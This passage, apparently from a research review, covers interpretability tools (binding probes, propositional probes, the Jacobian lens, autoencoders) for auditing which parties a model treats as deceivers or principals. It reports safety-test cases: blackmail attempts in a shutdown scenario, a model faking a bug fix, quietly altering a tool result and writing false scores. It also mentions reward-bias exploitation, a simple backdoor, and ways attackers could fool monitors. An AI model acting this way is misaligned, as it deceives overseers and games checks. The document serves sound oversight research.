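A probe trained only on characters' own descriptions would therefore probably miss the copies that appear later. An auditor could also assign a trait to the wrong person. Researchers often label a feature from the text where it is most active, and Bogdan and Lindsey warn that this could mislabel features that describe an earlier entity. For example, a feature that is active during Bob's description might mean that Alice is dishonest.

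### Which questions use the copy

The next experiments tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the copy of Alice's information at Bob's tokens. They used short lists of sentences, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave."

To test order, the researchers asked the model who came after Alice. In a second prompt, they swapped the names Alice and Carol, so David came after Alice. They copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second prompt into the first, which made the model more likely to answer "David". The words in those two sentences were the same in both prompts, so the change must have come from what the activations encoded about the preceding text.

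The researchers also asked the model whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Patching would have been misleading because the copied activation could already contain the model's judgement that two traits conflict, so they used steering instead. At the word "cool", they removed the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the direction for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse edit made it less likely to. The edits worked on the MLPs' input, but not on the keys and values that later tokens attend to. The MLPs at Bob's token therefore seem to compare the two characters.

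In two more patching experiments, the questions were whether anyone was tall and what the tall character's name was. Changing the copy made almost no difference in either experiment.

| Question | Effect of changing Alice's own tokens | Effect of changing the copy at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Shifts the answer | Shifts the answer |
| Do neighbouring traits conflict? | Unclear, since opposite edits both favour "yes" | Shifts the answer |
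| Is anyone tall? | Shifts the answer | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Shifts the answer | Almost none |

A probe can decode Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but the model answers questions about the trait from Alice's own tokens. The experiments changed one record at a time, so they don't rule out that the model uses the copy in Bob's tokens as a backup when the original is missing. They show that a model can use a record for one question but not for another.

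An auditor who shows that a model uses a binding for one purpose therefore can't assume that it uses the binding for another. Suppose a transcript introduces an impostor and then a genuine colleague. A probe at the colleague's tokens might correctly indicate that the previous party was an impostor, and the model might use that record to detect that the two parties conflict. The record could still have no effect on whether the model follows the impostor's instructions.

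### Two bindings on one word

In these lists, the model can ignore the copy because Alice's own tokens contain the answer. Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that prevent this: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with "drinks". In the first sentence, both names come before "food", so the model has to record both relationships at that word or later.

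The researchers tested models on 400 such prompts and used two controls. The *separated* control gives each relationship its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." The *flipped* control puts the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." This version still has two people and one object, but the model can record each relationship at a different name.

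A model can score 75 percent on the main test without being able to handle both bindings. If it records only one of the two people at each object, it will answer half the questions correctly. On the other half, it can guess between food and drinks and be right half the time, so its expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes, and so did some closed models, such as GPT-4o. Most models were nearly perfect on the separated control and did much better on the flipped one, so neither the vocabulary nor the number of people explains the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the newest models tested, succeeded most consistently.

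Bogdan and Lindsey examined only these closed models' answers, not their activations, so the results don't show how the models succeed. The models might combine each person and verb into a single vector, use separate slots at the same token, or move one of the relationships to the next token. Each method would need a different reading tool, and a tool developed on open models that fail the test might not work for any of these methods.

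The prompts also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing can first restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", which puts each binding in its own sentence. An auditor might then be able to read the binding from the model's reasoning but not from its activations at the original sentence.

### User and assistant turns

Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the probing experiment with conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The slots for the current and previous character appeared again. Another slot contained earlier characters that the current speaker had described, so its contents switched between the user's characters and the assistant's when the speaker changed.

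Slots in Qwen3-32B are therefore relative to the current speaker, not permanently tied to the user or the assistant. A probe trained on user turns to detect "information that came from the user" might detect the assistant's information during assistant turns. The only lasting difference between the two speakers was that characters described by the user remained somewhat easier to decode in later turns. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that training may teach a model that the assistant's reply should depend on the user's preceding message more than the user's message depends on the assistant's.

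In another version, the user and the assistant each described themselves in one turn. The probe read their traits from the same slots as those of invented characters, with similar accuracy. The researchers also found no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-235B.

So an auditor can't count on finding a dedicated place where a model keeps facts about its user. But the traits came from a game about personalities, and a fact such as "I am a night owl" has no bearing on whether the model should follow the user's instructions. A model could treat information about who has authority differently.

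It is also unclear how far the finer structure generalises. Qwen3-0.6B had only the slots for the current and previous character, and Qwen and Llama models organised their other slots differently. The neat arrangement broke down when a speaker described several characters in one turn, as speakers normally do in real conversations.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots could eventually help detect sycophancy. If a model claims to reason independently while its activations contain the user's opinion, the opinion may be influencing its answer. An auditor would have to test whether it does, since a model also needs to represent an opinion to disagree with it.

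### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

A model can encode the right binding and still give the wrong answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) assigned "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with long stretches of filler, and asked for the first value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value after 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the researchers restated the correct binding at regular intervals.

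Karim and colleagues describe the answer as encoded but not used. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows that a probe's success on a model's errors doesn't reveal where the model went wrong. Suppose the correct answer is either A or B. The model always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses A, even though the information has reached the output scores and the correct answer can always be read from its score for B.

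They tested this on errors by a fully trained Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. A decoder that read the final activation identified the correct answer 14 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a decoder that read only the model's scores for the possible answers. This small test therefore found no sign that the activation contained more information than the scores.

Any mismatch between the bindings a model encodes and those it uses is a problem for auditors. A probe trained on correct labels could classify an email's sender as an impostor while the model carries out the sender's request.

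A probe can also miss a binding because the model hasn't needed it yet. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tested probes at the end of prompts with a query about one of seven boxes. The probes detected whether an object was in that box with nearly 90 percent accuracy, but located objects across all the boxes with less than 30 percent accuracy.

An auditor can't tell from a probe's weights whether the model uses what the probe reads, as *Decodability is Not Causality* argues for truth probes, and so has to intervene on the model. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does this in small models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode three properties of the sequence, including how deeply the brackets were nested. Removing the directions for two of them had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to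 the bracket that the third property identifies made performance collapse.

Whenever the probe disagreed with the model's answer, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered the activation towards the probe's answer. In the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push of the same size. At an early stage of training, the same method corrected only 56 of 298 errors and slightly reduced overall accuracy, because it also made some correct answers wrong. The result in the fully trained model shows only that the model responds to steering along this direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the unmodified model may not use the direction at all.

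## Decoders trained to read bindings, tested when outputs mislead

If a model encodes a binding correctly but gives a wrong answer, a decoder that reads the binding directly could expose the error. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a decoder for this purpose and tested it on a model they had induced to answer falsely. Their *propositional probes* turn activations into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), so an auditor would get a list of facts instead of words.

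### From activations to statements

The researchers used Tulu-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and a fixed set of 60 first names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. Each passage makes six statements, giving each of two people a country, a food and an occupation. The researchers generated passages from a fixed template, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They trained the probes only on the templated passages but used some stories and translations to set the detection thresholds.

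One part of the decoder detects words, using a separate *domain probe* for each of the four domains (names, countries, foods and occupations). To build the vector for Italy, the researchers averaged the activations at tokens that carry "Italy" and subtracted the average over all the countries. The country probe takes the dot product of each token's activation with all 16 country vectors. It outputs the country with the highest score, or nothing if every score is below a threshold.

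The other part works out which name goes with which attribute. It relies on binding IDs, the tags that a model attaches to both members of a pair. Feng and Steinhardt had estimated the difference between two tags, which is enough to swap them but doesn't show how a person's tag relates to the matching country's tag. The new method looks for the *binding subspace*, a small set of directions that contains the tags, by erasing the tags and measuring which changes restore them:

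1. The researchers take a prompt such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." They move the two people's tags to the midpoint between them, and do the same with the countries' tags. The model can no longer match the pairs, so it gives each country a probability of about one half.
2. They add a small vector x to John's activation and subtract it from Mary's. They also add a vector y to Spain's activation and subtract it from Singapore's.
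3. They ask where each person lives and average the probabilities of the two correct answers. This average is the binding strength F(x, y).

Changing only the people's activations shouldn't help, because the countries' tags would still be identical. F should rise only when x and y match, which suggests the approximation

F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

Each entry of the matrix H is then a second derivative of F, which measures how much a change in one entry of x alters the effect of a change in one entry of y. The researchers calculate H from the model and keep its 50 strongest directions, U, with their strengths, S. The similarity between the activations at tokens s and t is

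d(s, t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

This formula multiplies one activation by another, which is the step that a linear probe can't perform.

In one of the paper's passages, Carol lives in Italy, likes apples and works as a secretary, while Samuel lives in Japan, likes salmon and works as a cleaner. The name probe finds the tokens for Carol and Samuel, and the country probe finds Italy and Japan. The algorithm then compares the activation at "Italy" with the activation at each name. If Carol's is the most similar, it outputs LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The relation must be "lives in" because a country in this closed world can only be where someone lives. The same steps for the other attributes produce the remaining five statements.

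Sixty names and 71 attributes make 4,260 possible statements. Ordinary probing would need a separate classifier for each, while the propositional probe needs only 131 word vectors and one binding subspace.

### How well the probes read ordinary passages

Feng and colleagues mainly scored the results with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of statements in both the decoded list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If the probe wrongly decoded Carol as the cleaner but got the other five statements right, the score would be 5/7, or about 0.71. A stricter measure, exact match, gives credit only when the whole list is correct.

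The baseline was to ask the model about each fact and restrict its answers to the listed options. The probes' Jaccard scores were within 10 percent of this baseline on the templates, the stories and the Spanish translations. In Spanish, their exact-match score was much lower than the baseline's, possibly because the food probe transferred poorly. Replacing the binding subspace with one learned from labelled examples made the results significantly worse. Extra words between a name and its attribute made no difference.

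The probes often failed when the word order was unusual. When a passage introduced Alice and Bob and then gave "the latter's" country before "the former's", the probes got both countries right only 44 percent of the time. Random assignment would give 25 percent, and matching by order alone would give zero, so the subspace seems to contain both the true binding and the order of mention. In 78 percent of the failures, the probes gave both countries to the same person. This implies that they swapped the two people in about 12 percent of all passages, an error that would look like a sensible reading.

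Requiring each country to go with a different person raised the score to 76 percent. An auditor couldn't impose that rule on a label like "attacker", because a conversation can contain two attackers or none. In passages about three people, the similarity score also separated the second and third poorly, though swapping their activations within the subspace swapped their countries. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 directions contain information unrelated to binding.

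### When the model's answers mislead

The researchers tested the probes in three settings where the model's answers were unreliable. In one, they put an instruction to answer incorrectly before the passage. In another, they fine-tuned the model to answer incorrectly whenever the input had a particular feature, which is a simple backdoor. In these two settings, the probes' outputs matched the passage more accurately than the model's answers did.

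This is encouraging, but both attacks targeted how the model answers questions. Neither gave it a reason to form a false record of who lived where, and a model has to represent the right answers to avoid them reliably. An impostor who convinces a model that they work for its developer poses a different kind of threat, because the model's own record would then be false.

The gender-bias test with the CEO who lives in Canada comes closer to this problem. The same passage says that a nurse lives in Singapore and that the person living in Singapore is male. No sentence says the nurse is male, so the model has to connect the two facts through the country. The probe succeeds if the activation at "nurse" is more similar to the one at "male" than to the one at "female".

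Dai and colleagues repeated this test in 2026 on the same model, using their cell-based regression and 400 passages. They estimated the earlier results from the original paper's bar charts.

| Method | Facts fit the stereotype | Facts contradict the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 100% | 56% |
| Propositional probe | 93% | 83% |
| Cell-based regression | 95% | 94% |

Asking the model was little better than guessing when the facts contradicted the stereotype. The propositional probe did much better but also lost accuracy. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model binds the facts and how it answers questions about them. Some of the probe's errors may therefore be correct readings of bindings that the model got wrong. Scoring against the passage can't separate these cases from failures of the probe.

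The regression's small drop suggests that the correct binding was available even in most of the passages where the propositional probe failed. But the comparison may overstate the regression's advantage, because Dai and colleagues fitted it to labelled examples with different entities but apparently the same template as the test passages, whereas the binding subspace came from simpler sentences about where people live. On real documents, the regression read bindings better when the documents resembled its training data, which is a limitation for auditors because their most important cases may not resemble that data at all.

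### What the probes leave out

The method's shortcut for identifying relations fails when two participants are of the same type. A country can only be where someone lives, but in "the model deceived the user", type alone doesn't show who deceived whom. The similarity score is symmetric, with d(model, user) equal to d(user, model), so the probes can't distinguish this sentence from "the user deceived the model". Feng and colleagues list role-filler binding among the things future work would have to add.

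The domain probes look for tokens that carry an attribute, such as an occupation. "Deceiver" could also be treated as an attribute and bound to a name, but usually no token marks a party as a deceiver. Only the gender test approaches this problem, and even there the passage contains the words "male" and "female".

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical assessment of such methods, calls the approach suggestive but highly regimented. It points out that training a classifier requires knowing which propositions are true, which is easy in an invented world but much harder in a realistic one. It adds that a method for reading beliefs doesn't obviously extend to goals. Treating someone as a principal involves both, since the model must believe something about the person and be disposed to follow their instructions.

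The tests also use short passages, most with two people, whereas retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists. The models date from 2023 and were already old when Feng and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. A second model, Llama-2-13b-chat, gave similar results, but it belongs to the same family as the first.

### Later tests on wrong answers

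A decoder is most useful when the model is wrong, so Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, measured accuracy on those cases. They gave 16 open models, with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters, a list of eight entities with a task for each, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity. A linear probe read the answer from the activation at the end of the question. Two models made too few errors to score. Among the other 14, the probe recovered the correct task for a median of 29 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing among the eight tasks.

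When the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each entity in turn, the probe's output changed to match the question, so it was reading a binding and not just a recent word. Still, at 29 percent, it would usually be wrong when the model was. Ravulapalli and Chadha report 73 percent in gpt-oss-20B, a larger and newer model. The probe's usefulness varies greatly between models, so an auditor would need to measure it on the model being audited.

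The probe can also detect errors. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari scored each of the model's answers by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe's answer differed from the model's. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signed score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079 on average. The probe's confidence without the sign gave no measurable improvement, since the probe could be confident and right while the model was wrong. However, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers did nearly as well as the signed score and requires no probe.

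Steering eight models towards the probe's answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, but it also made 3 to 36 percent of the previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model. The researchers also report that the probe had limited success with bindings that a later instruction overwrites, as might happen when a party's standing changes during a conversation.

*Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether models represent possible outcomes before choosing an action. Linear decoders read the model's choice almost perfectly, but a binding probe for arbitrary labels, which combined an activation with an average vector for each label, couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt gave explicitly. This may be because an average vector contains no tag from the particular prompt. Without the check on explicitly given states, the probe's failure on unchosen actions could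 have looked like evidence that the model doesn't represent them.

### What "reliable" would require

Accuracy that looks high in an experiment can be far too low for an audit. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any of these studies.

Suppose that a tool reads each binding correctly 95 percent of the time, and an auditor needs three bindings: the contractor is the deceiver, the model is the one deceived, and the model treats the contractor as a principal. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading the whole statement correctly is

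0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

Errors may not be independent, since a confusing sentence could cause the tool to misread several bindings at once. Accuracy on the whole statement would be 95 percent if errors always occurred together and 85 percent if they never did. If errors were independent, the tool would need about 98.3 percent accuracy on each binding to read the whole statement correctly 95 percent of the time.

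False alarms are a bigger problem, because most conversations are harmless. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains the dangerous statement, and that the tool detects 86 percent of these but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
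| Alarms | 86 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Perfect detection would barely help, because it would add only 14 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the tool could raise a false alarm on only about one in 12,000 harmless conversations.

A second check could reduce the first tool's alarms to a manageable number. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first tool's, about 74 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. A second probe on the same activations would probably not make independent errors, because a sentence that causes an error in one probe could easily cause an error in the other.

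Showing that a tool is good enough would also take a large test. A tool with a perfect score on 400 passages, the size of the gender-bias test, could still have an error rate of up to about 0.75 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that false alarms occur less than once in 12,000 conversations would take roughly 35,000 harmless conversations, similar to those the tool will monitor, without a single false alarm. Even a low average error rate would offer little protection against an attacker who discovered that the tool misreads sentences with "the former" and "the latter" and used such sentences deliberately.

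## Whether general-purpose reading tools recover who does what

Propositional probes can read only names and attributes listed in advance. Auditors also have tools that need no list and that turn an activation into words or sentences about whatever the model represents there, which helps when nobody knows what to look for. Nobody designed these tools to read bindings, so the question is how much information about bindings they recover.

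### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic's researchers introduced the *Jacobian lens* (J-lens) in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If one nudges an activation slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely and others less likely. A *Jacobian* is a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in the input changes a little. The researchers compute it for the effect of an activation h, at layer ℓ and position t, on the last layer's activations at that position and all later ones. They then average over positions and a thousand prompts:

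J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale it, and apply W_U, the fixed matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores:

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The highest-scoring words form the readout. Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts shows what the activation disposes the model to say across them, including words it never says in the current one. A Jacobian from a single prompt would also reflect how that particular prompt uses the activation. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, the lens's readout partway through the word "crookedly" included "orange".

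The lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction, but only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The *J-space* component of an activation is the part that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few such directions. It never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, yet it has a large influence on what a model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then tried to replace the chosen item with another, using vectors for whole concepts. When they used only the J-space part of each vector, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. When they used the rest of the vector, which has about 93 percent of the variance, this happened in 5 percent of trials.

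Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the readout is a bag of concepts, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate. They think it plausible that the model gives its concepts roles and relations that the lens can't show.

The averaging step may remove information about roles. Suppose a direction encodes that the doctor is the agent. It would make "doctor" more likely when a later question is about who gave the treatment, and less likely when it is about who received it. Averaged over many contexts, these effects would partly cancel, so the direction would add little to the score for "doctor".

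A later version, the R-lens (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026, *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*), gives clearer lists in early layers. It treats some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants when computing the Jacobian, which limits the build-up of errors. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens lists "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens lists it at layer 14. Its developers describe its output as a ranked list of words, like the J-lens's, although Dawlah and colleagues describe the R-lens as organising its directions by relation instead of by word. Blank and colleagues' tests included misspellings, rhymes and unnamed topics, but none depended on who did what.

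### What the lists showed in audits

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read about the affair, the lens listed "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, it listed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model's turn to respond, it listed "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The lens had also listed "fake" and "fictional" earlier. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

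Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work, is cautious about that last result. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he points out that removing these directions may just stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, which would change the rest of its reasoning.

The lists also don't show who would do what to whom. "Threat" presumably refers to the shutdown, in which the model is the victim. "Threatening" could describe the executive's plan or the model's possible response. The researchers conclude that the model was considering coercion, which is reasonable because they knew the scenario sometimes leads models to blackmail. But a model worried that somebody else might blackmail the executive could produce many of the same words.

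Counting words about concealment could mislead an auditor, as a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. The model silently replaced a tool's incorrect result with the correct one. The lens listed "hiding" as the model was calling the tool and "secret" just after the incorrect result came back. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the operator's system prompt, which had described tool calls as private. The count would include both words, although only "secret" could refer to what the model was about to conceal.

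Nanda considers the lens a good source of hypotheses but a weaker way to check them, and expects it to produce many false positives. This weakness matters for finding out who is deceiving whom, because hypotheses about that are harder to check than to come up with.

### Looking for agent and patient in the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space contains the roles that the word lists leave out. They used Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Only the larger Gemma had been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model 2,400 sentences, each pairing a doctor with a nurse, a teacher with a student, or a driver with a passenger.

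They first tested how the model interpreted each sentence. In an example with a doctor and a lawyer, they added "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The" and compared the probabilities of "doctor" and "lawyer" as the next word.

| Sentence | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% | +8.37 |
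| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% | −2.38 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the doctor's probability to the lawyer's, so a positive number means that the model gives the doctor the higher probability. The model gets all four sentences right, but by a smaller margin when the lawyer gives the treatment, perhaps because lawyers rarely treat patients.

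The researchers then trained linear probes to tell whether a person was the agent or the patient, using activations about three-quarters of the way through the layers. They compared the full residual stream with its J-space component, built from 16 word directions, and with the remainder after removing that component. As a control, they used a random 16-dimensional subspace. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence. Guessing would give 50 percent.

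| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the J-space component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Removing the J-space component barely reduced the probe's performance, and the component alone was slightly less informative than random directions. More flexible probes didn't eliminate the gap. One of them could multiply pairs of entries, which reading a tensor product can require.

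#### Changing the answer without changing the binding

A steering experiment on roles can easily mislead, because a push can make the model say "doctor" more often without changing the role it assigns to the doctor. In the example above, the average log-odds are 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. If a push added 1 to all four values, the model would be more likely to say "doctor" in every sentence, but the gap would still be 10.25. If the push made the model represent the doctor as the agent, the values for the patient sentences would rise towards those for the agent sentences, and the gap would shrink. Dawlah and colleagues use this shrinkage, averaged over pushes towards agent and towards patient, as their binding score.

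Each push moved the activation in the direction calculated to affect the model's answer most. On Gemma-3-27B, the strongest push shifted the answers by 1.26 on average, but the binding score was −0.18, so the gap grew slightly. Pushing along the direction for somebody who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef, gave a score of −0.22. The smaller Gemma showed the same pattern. On Qwen, the pushes didn't consistently shift the answers in the intended direction.

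The researchers conclude that the workspace contains directions that steer what a model reports about roles, but not the directions the model uses to assign those roles. However, they describe fitting each direction to the full residual stream, with no step that restricts it to the J-space. The steering result is therefore less direct evidence about the lens than the probing result is.

#### Removing the J-space

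For the ablation, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at one layer and asked the model about roles again. For comparison, they also asked it which person fitted a professional cue. The last two columns show how much more the model's margin fell on role questions than on comparison questions, with each fall measured as a share of the starting margin.

| At the word for the person | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Extra damage to binding | Same, for a random subspace |
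|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Only the result for Gemma-3-27B clearly shows damage to binding. Two other versions of the lens, including the R-lens, gave nearly the same figure. The large drop in the smaller Gemma is hard to interpret because accuracy on the comparison questions fell too, and the two tasks didn't meet the researchers' requirement of similar difficulty. Ablation at the end of the sentence had almost no effect in any model.

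### How far the negative result goes

The probe scored about 98 percent on the residual stream and 58 percent on the J-space when tested on pairs of people that also appeared in its training data. A probe can do well on familiar pairs without learning a general role, as the theory of tensor products predicts. On a pair left out of training, it scored 59 to 64 percent on the full residual stream at the word for the person, and 51 to 52 percent on the J-space. At the end of the sentence, it scored 28 percent on the full residual stream and 32 percent on the J-space. For an auditor who will meet unfamiliar parties, the lens therefore loses much less than the first comparison suggests, because a linear probe on the full residual stream hardly works either.

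The results on new pairs are also erratic. On Qwen, probes on the random subspace reached 71 percent at the word for the person, well above probes on the full residual stream, even though the subspace contains no information that the full stream lacks. The probes had only two pairs to learn from at a time, which was evidently too few for them to use the available information well.

Another problem is that the question about roles came after the sentence, so the model processed the sentence without any cue that roles would matter. Gurnee and colleagues found that such cues affect what enters the J-space. When they asked a model to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, the word "past" never appeared in the lens, even though the model used the right tense. When they first asked about the time of the events, "past" appeared while the model processed the same passage. The same might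 be true of roles. The top words that Dawlah and colleagues found for their sentences included "noun", "passive" and "ambiguous", which may mean the model processed the sentences as a grammar exercise. Putting the question first would show whether a role enters the J-space when the task requires it, but Dawlah and colleagues don't report that test.

The steering result has a more basic weakness. To check that their edits were strong enough, the researchers tried swapping the word directions for two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the model more likely to name the nurse. They had required the probability of the other person's name to change by at least five percentage points, but it changed by less than half a point in all three models. If an edit can't change which word the model represents, its failure to change that word's role is weak evidence about how the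 model represents roles. The original lens researchers swapped words successfully in Claude by editing every token position, but this study edited one position at one layer. By that layer, later positions may already have copied the relevant information from the edited position.

Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that the failed check limits the steering result. They suggest copying in the activation from the sentence with the roles reversed, to see how large an effect a successful edit should have.

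They also argue that because ablating the J-space did damage in Gemma-3-27B, their method can detect a role for the J-space when there is one, so the absence of damage elsewhere is real. This is fairly convincing for Qwen, where the J-space ablation changed the activation about five times as much as the random one and still did little harm. But the method could work at one layer of one model and still target the wrong place in another. The larger Gemma also differs from the other two models in its instruction training and from the smaller Gemma in size, so we can't tell from this study why it responded differently.

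The Gemma-3-27B results seem contradictory because a probe can barely read roles from the J-space, yet removing it makes the model worse at answering questions about roles. One possible explanation is that the J-space contains the fillers and the rest of the activation records their roles, so the model would need both to answer "the doctor". Losing the fillers should also have lowered accuracy on the comparison questions, which stayed at 92 percent, but the model may have been able to answer those from other tokens. If this explanation is right, the lens shows an auditor fillers that the model uses, but not their roles.

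### What the transcript and the token position add

A fair objection is that auditors don't read the lens's word list on its own. They also have the transcript and know at which token each word appeared. In another Opus 4.6 case, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and claim to have found it. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the verb "add". Because the model was writing at the time, the auditor could be fairly confident that the model was the one faking.

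Training may also make the lists easier to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with a version trained to act as an assistant. A user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that all the pain was gone. At the word "is" in the remark about pain, the assistant's list included "unsafe" and "WARNING", while the base model's included words such as "pain" and "feels". After training, words listed while the model reads a user's message can thus express the assistant's reaction, which gives the auditor some evidence of whose assessment they reflect.

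Even when we know who is reacting, we may not be able to tell who is acting. In messages where a user mentioned a bereavement, the researchers looked for "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" as signs of the assistant's response. We can't tell from the list alone that the grief is the user's and the sympathy is the assistant's. The same is true of more dangerous words. While reading fabricated search results, Opus 4.5 had "fraud" and "poison" in its J-space because somebody else was trying to trick it. While reading about the affair, Sonnet 4.5 had "leverage" there, apparently because it had noticed something it could use itself. Both models were reading material that others had written, so the position in the transcript can't explain the difference.

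The assistant's point of view may also be less dominant than the Tylenol example suggests. When the researchers removed the J-space contents, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a flatter, more mechanical way both about its own experience and about the feelings of a person opening an unexpected letter. They suggest that the J-space may be only weakly tied to the assistant's perspective.

Position could help more if the lens showed only facts about whoever the text is currently describing. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel between the J-space and Bogdan and Lindsey's slot for the current character, but they don't test it. That slot was the only one the model could use to answer direct questions about traits. If the lens reads only that slot, a word it shows at Bob's tokens should describe Bob, not Alice.

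Token position is therefore most informative when the model is carrying out an action that the auditor can already see in the transcript. It is much less informative while the model is still reading and planning, when a warning would be more useful. Even during the action, it helps little in identifying the victim. When Opus 4.6 typed false numbers into a score file, the lens listed "manipulation", which doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead the user, an automated grader or nobody in particular.

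### Tools with larger vocabularies, and tools that write sentences

A sparse autoencoder's features can represent more than single words, so its dictionary could in principle include one for "user as deceiver". It also covers the part of the activation outside the J-space, where Dawlah and colleagues could decode roles for familiar pairs. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features there are mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping, so one might expect grammatical roles to be among them. But someone still has to find the right features and label them correctly, and neither study tests whether features separate the two members of a minimal pair.

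In audits, sparse autoencoders have also had trouble showing how facts connect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find out why a model behaved oddly. The researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but none for the idea that the model was exploiting a scoring system. The autoencoder didn't reliably make the agents more successful.

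#### Natural language autoencoders

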